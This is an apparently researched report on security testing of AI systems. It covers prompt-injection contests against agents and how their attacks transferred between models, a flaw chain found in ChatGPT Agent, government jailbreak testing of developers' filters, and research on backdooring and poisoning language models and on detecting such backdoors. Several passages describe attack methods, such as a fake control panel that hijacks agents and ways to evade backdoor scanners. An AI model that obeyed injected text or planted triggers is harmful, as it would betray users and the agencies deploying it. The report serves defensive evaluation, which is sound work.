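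| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 200 |

These rates are far below the 81 per cent that the US AI Safety Institute measured in its laboratory test of an older Claude model. The models had changed, but the institute also reported the success rate of its best attack, whereas the contest counted every attempt, including beginners' first tries and the drafts that skilled entrants discarded.

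Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected text. They point out that real attackers seldom see the whole conversation, and that the organisers had asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. Those conditions favour the attacker, but the rates are averages over participants of mixed ability. They are not an upper bound on what the best participants can do, and an agency should worry about attackers of that skill.

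The number of scenarios in which a model failed at least once is a better guide to the danger from a determined attacker. Entrants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. With more time, they might have hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24 too. For every model, successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so entrants do not seem to have been running out of attacks that worked.

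More capable models were not reliably safer. The success rate of attacks on a model correlated only weakly with the model's score on a test of graduate-level science (*r* = −0.31), and with 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw ability.

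Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best in it. Entrants could not have favoured them deliberately, because the website gave each model a random false name. Most models also faced a similar number of entrants, between 130 and 160. However, the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and it is unclear whether this helped or hurt those three.

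### The contest of 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and much larger Gray Swan contest. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded. UK AISI sponsored the contest with several developers and coordinated the judging with the US AI Safety Institute. An AI system judged each entry first, and experts from the institutes were available to hear appeals.

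One of the 44 scenarios closely resembles the help desk. The agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and its standing instructions forbade it to look up anyone but the current patient. Entrants had to obtain someone else's record, and they did. The rule existed only in the instructions, and the lookup tool accepted any patient's number. In another scenario, entrants had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal price.

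Entrants could attack by talking to the agent or by planting text in material it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and planted ones in 27.1 per cent. The difference was larger for forbidden actions, such as unsafe use of a tool, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2 per cent of sessions and planted ones in 36.8 per cent. Not every scenario allowed both kinds of attack, so some of this gap may come from the tasks. Still, a threat model that covers only attacks by users would miss the route that succeeded more often.

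Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of sessions but only about 3.4 per cent of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million). Most of the difference is probably because an entrant could make several attempts within a session. A contest's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

The share of attempts that succeeded barely changed between the two contests, from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. This is weak evidence about whether agents became safer, because the later contest used different models and made success harder by allowing only planted text and usually requiring concealment. Every model in the 2025 contest failed in every scenario, while Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all attacks in 24 of 37 scenarios in the later one. But Opus faced only 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 82,000 for each 2025 model, so its better result may not mean it was safer.

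### Transfer of attacks between models

Entrants hijacked every model in both contests, but each model might have had its own flaw that some entrant happened to find. If the same text hijacks models that different companies trained separately, the cause is more likely to be something the models share. Such transfer between models is therefore the best evidence from these contests that an untested product would have the same weakness.

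To measure how well attacks transferred between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack unchanged against all 13 models in the contest and two others. They left out attacks that involved operating a screen when testing models without image support.

Only 44 of the selected attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never succeeded against Opus and succeeded 1 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 25 to 64 per cent against more vulnerable models. In the 2025 contest, attacks had also transferred more easily from strong models to vulnerable ones than the reverse, and models from the same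 developer had tended to share weaknesses.

The figures for the Opus attacks are more substantial than they look, because even a successful attack often failed when the researchers repeated it against the same model. Repeats against the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. Some attacks on Opus were therefore about as reliable against another company's model as against Opus itself.

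Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with little change in wording. Dziemian and colleagues represented the meaning of each successful attack as a list of numbers and grouped attacks with very similar numbers. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one entrant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The entrant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. The agents apparently treated the panel as coming from their operator, which is the confusion of instructions and data described earlier.

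Entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may explain part of the transfer. Someone who perfected a text on the easier models before trying it on Opus would naturally end up with one that worked on both. The transfer rates are also imprecise because there were only 44 attacks, some of which may be variations on one idea. These factors could make the rates too high, but they do not explain why a single text could work on so many models.

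A systemic weakness need not be permanent. The selected attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Better training presumably helped, but contestants had not attacked the newer model directly, and new attacks might have succeeded more often.

These results make a second model a poor backup for an agency. If an email hijacks a help desk running on the most resistant model, the same email will often work on another company's model. Attackers who practise on free models are less of a concern, because what they learn there seldom works against the strongest models. Federal testers can learn most from the few attacks that beat the best models. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will receive data from the contest and use it to improve its own measurements.

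### Prizes and self-selected entrants

The $40,000 prize fund is less than $5 for each successful attack. A criminal who could empty bank accounts with one good attack would have reason to spend much longer on it. The 2025 contest awarded prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes encourages people to reuse a working attack on easy targets, while a prize for the first success encourages them to try the hard ones. A different scoring system would have produced different success rates from the same people and models.

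Successful attacks also far outnumber discoveries. In the 2026 paper, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but entrants could change one word of an attack and count it again. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

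Nobody knows how the entrants compare with real attackers. They volunteered, and many were probably hobbyists or security researchers. Spies and professional criminals have little reason to enter and show developers their best methods. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. Successful attacks are much more informative because they show that a system is vulnerable, no matter who found the attack or why.

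The contests make more information public than most government testing does, but they don't release everything. Dziemian and colleagues published their results, the software for running the scenarios, and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable models, and CAISI and UK AISI received everything. Outsiders can therefore reuse the scenarios but cannot recalculate the success rates. This is a reasonable compromise, since a full release would have given attackers thousands of working attacks.

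Gray Swan now repeats the contest with new scenarios, so that models cannot simply learn the old ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking agents in the software that customers use. This fills an important gap, because nobody in the 2025 contest or the contest behind the 2026 paper could win by finding a bug in a real product. Entrants in the 2025 contest attacked agents with simulated tools, and those in the other could only fill in a marked space in a prepared conversation.

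### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, CAISI found such bugs in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a remote computer and can use websites where the user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had access to the agent before OpenAI released it in July, which helped CAISI's testers understand how the system was built. That knowledge helped them when they attacked the released version, but they found the bugs too late to protect the first customers.

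The team found two previously unknown conventional software flaws. At first it thought nobody could exploit them because the product's other protections blocked them. Combining the flaws with agent hijacking got past those protections, including several that relied on AI. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI's testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help them look for the flaws.

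OpenAI does not explain exactly how the parts fitted together, but the general idea is the same as in the help desk example. An attacker may be able to use a hijacked agent to reach a flaw they could not reach from outside. A conventional security team might have given these two flaws a low priority, and a team that tested only the model might have found the hijacking without realising how much damage it could do. The result supports Sinha and colleagues' case for merging the two kinds of team.

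OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. A fix can be that quick when an attack depends on an ordinary bug, because removing one step stops the attack. But this fix did not solve hijacking in general. The models that entrants hijacked in the Gray Swan contest included GPT-5, which OpenAI released the month after the fix.

The 50 per cent success rate is hard to compare with any figure from the contests because it covers one finished attack by experts, and OpenAI does not say how many times CAISI tried the attack or how long the team worked on it. Finding the attack matters more than its success rate, because even a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a logged-in account would have required a fix.

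### The tests of developers' safeguards

Anthropic gave government testers deeper access than a contest could offer. They tested its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that try to detect jailbreaks. Before release, they also tested the versions protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the filters, versions of the models with every level of protection from none to full, design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave each text.

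A tester with access to an unprotected model can first develop an attack that works, then add the defences one at a time to see which stops it. The scores also show the tester whether a failed attempt came close, which an outsider without this access can't see.

The testers found that misleading statements inside a text could fool an early version of the filters. They also found ways to disguise forbidden requests, and several universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. They built a program that improved a weak jailbreak until it was effective. Anthropic says it patched the misleading-statement weakness. After one of the universal jailbreaks, it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. It gives no dates for these changes, so outsiders can't compare its response time with OpenAI's single day. It also credits most of the findings to the British and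 American testers jointly, so CAISI's own contribution is hard to judge.

UK AISI examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in a similar way from May 2025. It saw non-public designs, used models without some of their usual restrictions, and read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its software, policy enforcement and filter training in response.

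Testing with this much help cannot show how likely an ordinary attacker is to succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. The tests can still show how the difficulty changes as a developer makes repairs. UK AISI judged that, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. This gives at least a rough indication of how difficult an attack would be, which neither NIST's proof nor a contest's success rate provides.

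Anthropic regards public reward programmes and expert teams as complementary, because a large crowd finds many different weaknesses while a few specialists with inside knowledge are better at finding subtle ones that take several steps to exploit. The evidence fits this fairly well. The contests covered dozens of models and showed which attacks transfer between them, whereas CAISI's small team examined one product and found a way into its users' accounts.

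### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

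The total of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST does not list them or say how many looked for ways to attack the model rather than measuring what it could do. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. These are ideal for capability tests, because refusals would hide the model's skills, but less useful for judging how well the finished product resists attack, unless the testers also have the protected version, as they did at Anthropic.

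The arrangement depends on goodwill and a rather fragile institution. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and that one director lost the job after four days. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate, since a government examination makes them look responsible and helps them influence what counts as safe.

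### How the results reach the public

Almost all public information about the 2025 examinations comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published their accounts on 12 September. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced the work in three paragraphs on 25 September and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same.

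The companies disclosed embarrassing facts, and OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent is specific enough to be useful to other developers. But each company chose what to include in its post and described problems that it had fixed or was working on, so readers cannot tell whether the testers found anything that the company declined to fix. For most of the 40 evaluations, the public has even less information. Officials have also withheld key documents about the White House's separate testing framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

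A developer can also decide who gets to test a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI, which had examined Anthropic's earlier safeguards, did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected American organisations could use the model at first. The British testers could still find weaknesses later, but Anthropic would then have to repair safeguards already in use.

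## Tests for defects planted in data and models

Hijacking an agency's AI help desk with an email is an attack on a model already in use. A backdoor is in the model before the agency buys it, so the natural time to look for one is before the purchase.

Suppose the agency runs an acceptance test that gives the model 5,000 archived emails with known correct answers and requires 98 per cent of the replies to be right. A model with a backdoor can pass, because it behaves like a clean model unless the trigger is present, and no archived email contains the trigger. Guessing triggers doesn't help much. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, so a tester who tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the harmful answer when it appeared. The tester also can't find the backdoor by reading the weights, as a programmer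 might find one in source code.

Ordinary test scores reveal almost nothing about a planted backdoor. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

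### From poisoned documents to a working backdoor

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training. The team planted a simple defect that makes the model write gibberish when its input contains a trigger (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

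Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a fixed string, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. During training, a model predicts the next token and adjusts its weights to make the actual token more likely. Because the tokens after the trigger were random, the model could do no better than spread probability across the whole vocabulary. The clean documents did not correct this behavior because they did not contain the trigger and the behavior did not affect predictions elsewhere. When someone later typed the trigger, the model picked its next words almost at random.

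The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more training data, and the 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times the smallest model's standard amount. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text becomes noticeably garbled when perplexity rises by about 50, and with 250 documents the trigger raised it by more than 200 by the end of training.

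Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. To poison 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training data, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same while developers collect more text from the web, poisoning gets easier as models grow.

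Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They also fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. In one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

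The figure of 250 is a narrow result because it comes from one conspicuous and fairly harmless effect in models much smaller than the leading ones. A more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's collection and past its filters. Most importantly, the team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

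*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* directly tested whether backdoors from initial training survive clean post-training. With one of two designs for the poisoned documents, the backdoors still worked in the finished agent, for both triggers tested and in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The other design left a much weaker backdoor. But poisoned data made up 0.1 per cent of these models' training data, so neither experiment showed that a few hundred documents can corrupt a finished agent.

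### Weights, triggers and internal activity

A tester can look for a backdoor by analysing the model's weights, trying to reconstruct the trigger, or watching the model's internal activity as it runs. These methods need different kinds of access, and an agency that rents a model through a vendor's website may have too little for any of them.

Weight analysis treats the model as a large table of numbers. The tester calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the spread, and trains a second program to use them to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The tester needs the weights and usually a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. The method is quick because it does not run the suspect model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector that checked a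 whole set of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. Weight analysis is easiest when the supplier fine-tuned a public model, because the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed.

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, works backwards from the effect. For an image classifier *f*, the tester takes each category *t* in turn and looks for the smallest change *δ* that solves

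minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* for almost every clean picture *x*

This resembles the formula for an evasion attack, except that a single change has to work on nearly every picture. If one category needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be a planted trigger. The tester needs some clean inputs, and needs the model's weights to calculate which adjustments help. The search can also take a lot of computing. On models that locate objects in pictures, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the test allowed ten minutes. A team at Purdue University later found ways to narrow the search.

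Words are harder to adjust gradually than pixels. One solution is to start with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and slowly force it towards a single word. Another Purdue detector, BAIT, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to give a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence becomes a strong cue for the next. BAIT tries every token as the start of a reply to a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if it tends to continue with the same sentence whatever the prompt. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so a tester can use it without seeing the weights.

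The third method uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a text. A simple classifier called a probe can learn what these numbers look like when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that separated such moments from normal ones with a score above 0.99 out of 1, even though their developers trained them without the trigger. The tester must be able to run the model and record its activations. A probe can catch a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for purchase.

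### IARPA's test rounds

The largest public test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. NIST ran the tests.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and organised them into rounds by task. A round might contain hundreds of image classifiers or a few language models. NIST published some of the models so that competing teams could develop detectors. It kept the rest on its own computers, where it ran each team's software without a network connection or human help. The software had to return a probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor. A second hidden set let NIST check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the first. Later rounds were harder partly because NIST published fewer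 examples, sometimes just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best result from the teams using trigger reconstruction and related methods.

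| Task of the models | Models in the test set | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in pictures, 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simple game, 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps, 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (language models), 2024 | 12 | not reported | 1.00 |

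Weight analysis did well on small models but tended to get worse as models grew, because a backdoor in a larger model can be spread more widely across many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds. Both methods did poorly on network traffic.

The perfect score on language models is limited evidence of reliability because the test set had only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses up to 39 per cent of similar ones could still have found all six. NIST had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker, who can try the trigger again in another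 email if it fails.

In an earlier round, however, which used models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

### Performance on unfamiliar models

A federal buyer would rarely have hundreds of labelled examples of the model it is about to buy, so a detector's performance on unfamiliar models matters more than its score on familiar ones. NIST's staff took detectors from three rounds of testing and ran each on models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did badly in the others, even though all three rounds used image classification models. One team's detectors improved, and some of its final versions did well on models from the oldest round and reasonably well on those from the middle one.

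Moving a detection method to a different kind of AI was harder still. Teams could keep the general idea but had to do substantial work to adapt it from images to text. Detectors were fairly tolerant of changes in a model's design and source data, but very sensitive to the type of trigger and to details of the model's training, such as the learning rate. One encouraging exception was BAIT, which got a perfect score on NIST's revised language-model round at its first attempt, with no adjustments.

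False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". An alarm caused by one may be useful to an agency that wants to know whether the model is safe, but accusing a supplier of sabotage on that basis would be a serious mistake.

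When a detector does find a backdoor, the buyer has to discard the model or repair it. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's ordinary accuracy kept)

One team scored above 0.9 in the image round, but the best entry in the language-model round scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after its repairs. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training also failed to remove backdoors from language models, and sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

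### Language-model scanners in 2026

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, and its final report describes language models as an unsolved "security crisis". Later results are somewhat more encouraging, at least for simple backdoors.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on a model's tendency to memorise its training data. It lets the model write freely and searches the output for fragments that behave like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models when the planted output was a fixed text, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed text.

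The scanner's first step is much less useful when the trigger is a theme or attitude rather than an exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the later steps depend on the texts that sampling produces.

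A detector can also fail suddenly once an attacker knows how it works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a method that reads a word of the trigger from the weights, without running the model or comparing it with known examples. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models. Khilar then simulated an attacker who kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method scans and filled part of the model with misleading changes. The method found the trigger in none of the 16 models altered this way. In eight of them, the misleading changes were random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, traces of the trigger remained at individual points in the weights, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it.

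BAIT has a similar limitation. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length, rather than a special word, as the trigger, and BAIT did not detect the backdoor.

Methods that examine a model's internal activity have done well on known types of trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted fixed triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. When the models' activations were broken down into simpler features, some of these identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. In tests on almost 25,000 prompts, the filter blocked 98.5 per cent of those with triggers and passed 96.6 per cent of the rest. At that rate, it would hold up about 340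 of every 10,000 ordinary emails sent to a help desk.

Real buyers usually know less than these experimenters did. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models designed around a more realistic buyer. This buyer has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and cannot be sure anything is wrong.

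### What a clean scan shows

How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends on how common backdoors are and how often the scanner misses them. Let *p* be the share of comparable models that have a backdoor, *m* the share of those that the scanner misses, and *f* the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The chance that a model has a backdoor after passing the scan is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

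Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41, or 12 per cent, and flagged no clean models. At those rates, a pass lowers the risk that a model has a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 800. But the calculation holds only for backdoors like those in the test. If the attacker has adapted to the scanner, as Khilar's did, the miss rate is close to 1 and the risk stays at about one in 100. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are the extreme case.

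Nobody knows the true value of *p*. Reese and colleagues report that scans of public model collections using TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, and that hidden triggers had not appeared outside research. These findings suggest such attacks are rare, although the scans would have missed many well-hidden ones.

If backdoors are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose the same agency scans 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, with a scanner that catches about 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. It will find about nine of the ten and flag about 50 clean models. Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20 per cent. Testers can check an alarm from trigger reconstruction by putting the suspected trigger into ordinary prompts and seeing what happens, but they cannot check an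 alarm from a weight statistic this way.

A scan that finds no backdoor means little unless its report states which types of trigger and effect the scan covered, what size and kind of models the scanner was tested on, and whether anyone tried to evade the scanner.

### Checks on origin and training data

Since a scan can miss so much, an agency might prefer to rely on a trustworthy supplier and clean training data. Origin checks take little effort and catch some attacks very reliably. One known attack is to upload an altered model under a name almost identical to that of a popular one. A digital signature exposes the substitution, as well as any change an intruder makes to the file on a hosting service. Such tampering is a realistic danger, as researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's and Hugging Face's hosting services that gave them access to other customers' models.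 An agency can also compare the network's structure with the published design, which would reveal a backdoor built into the structure.

But a signature cannot reveal poisoned training data or tampering by the vendor's own staff. Reuters, citing Chinese media, reported that an intern at ByteDance had allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

Checking the data is much harder than checking a signature. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, only about one in 620,000 of the documents used to train the 13-billion-weight model was poisoned (250 out of the equivalent of about 155 million, based on the poisoned documents' average length). A filter could probably catch pages of random tokens, but other poison is less obvious. In several of TrojAI's cybersecurity rounds, the testers added triggers only to harmless files and kept the "harmless" labels, so every poisoned example was correctly labelled.

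Some backdoors leave no trace in the training data. An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them directly, and Reese and colleagues describe a method that needed only 15 pairs of examples to plant a trigger that often worked nearly every time. A complete record of the original training data would not reveal the edit, so the agency would also need proof that the file it received came directly from that training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that even the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor.

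Origin checks can therefore replace inspection only for tampering that happens after the vendor signs the file. For earlier tampering, the agency relies on the vendor's own controls, which may be good. A vendor that records every step from raw data to final weights can prevent some attacks that no scanner would detect. Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for one organisation to vet all the public data and models it builds on. They recommend combining origin checks with scans, filters on incoming text and monitoring of the model in use.

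### SABER and military systems in the field

A backdoor in a military vehicle's vision software is useful to an enemy only if the trigger works in real conditions. A painted pattern may be muddy, badly lit or seen from the wrong angle, and the vehicle may have other sensors that the pattern does not fool. DARPA, the Defense Department's research arm, says that researchers have confirmed the danger of data poisoning and adversarial patches mostly in simulations or controlled physical tests, and that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

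DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to measure those risks. DARPA wants to build an exemplary AI red team that can attack military systems as an enemy would, using poisoned data, physical objects, electronic warfare and ordinary hacking. In a DARPA article, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian describes the need to explore how an enemy could combine attacks. A scan of the model file cannot measure the effect of such combinations.

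The planned targets include a driverless ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors at once. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about the target, so that DARPA can measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters. CAISI's examinations and the public hijacking contests could not isolate the effect of that knowledge because they differed in many other ways too.

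DARPA awarded contracts in February 2026 to companies including BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. BAE Systems' contract was worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Lockheed Martin's was worth $4.7 million, according to the contract-tracking site BidPulsar. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the programme.

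## Tests of how well AI finds and exploits software flaws

Capability tests measure how well an AI model can attack other systems. The government's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, but CAISI and UK AISI have published results from other tests of the same skill.

### Single tasks and simulated networks

The simplest hacking tests give a model one problem at a time. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small program or website and retrieve a hidden string. UK AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four difficulty levels. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert tasks, according to UK AISI.

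A real break-in takes many steps. An attacker might get into one machine, find a password there, and use it on a second machine. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step and gets only one try. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95³², or 19 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 72 per cent. This arithmetic is only rough because real agents can retry, but a good score on single tasks is still a poor guide to success in a whole attack.

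Testers measure how far AI models get in carrying out whole attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and a 32-step path from first access to full control, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

Exploit-development benchmarks fall between these two. The tester gives the model a known flaw in real software and measures how close the model comes to building a working exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to an attacker's advantage.

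### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because AI companies differ widely in speed and price.

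Many earlier benchmarks, including CyberGym, which covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, counted a crash as success. But a crash is usually just a nuisance, and a serious attacker wants to run their own code on the victim's machine. ExploitBench divides the route from the flaw to that goal into 16 milestones. The table groups these milestones. For three of the models, it gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one milestone in each group over three runs.

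| Stage | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger it | Make the flawed version behave differently from the repaired one, for example by crashing | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| Gain limited control | Manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain attacks | 35 | 13 | 0 |
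| Escape the sandbox | Read or change memory outside it, or learn where things are stored there | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | Make it jump to an address that the grader chose | 18 | 1 | 0 |
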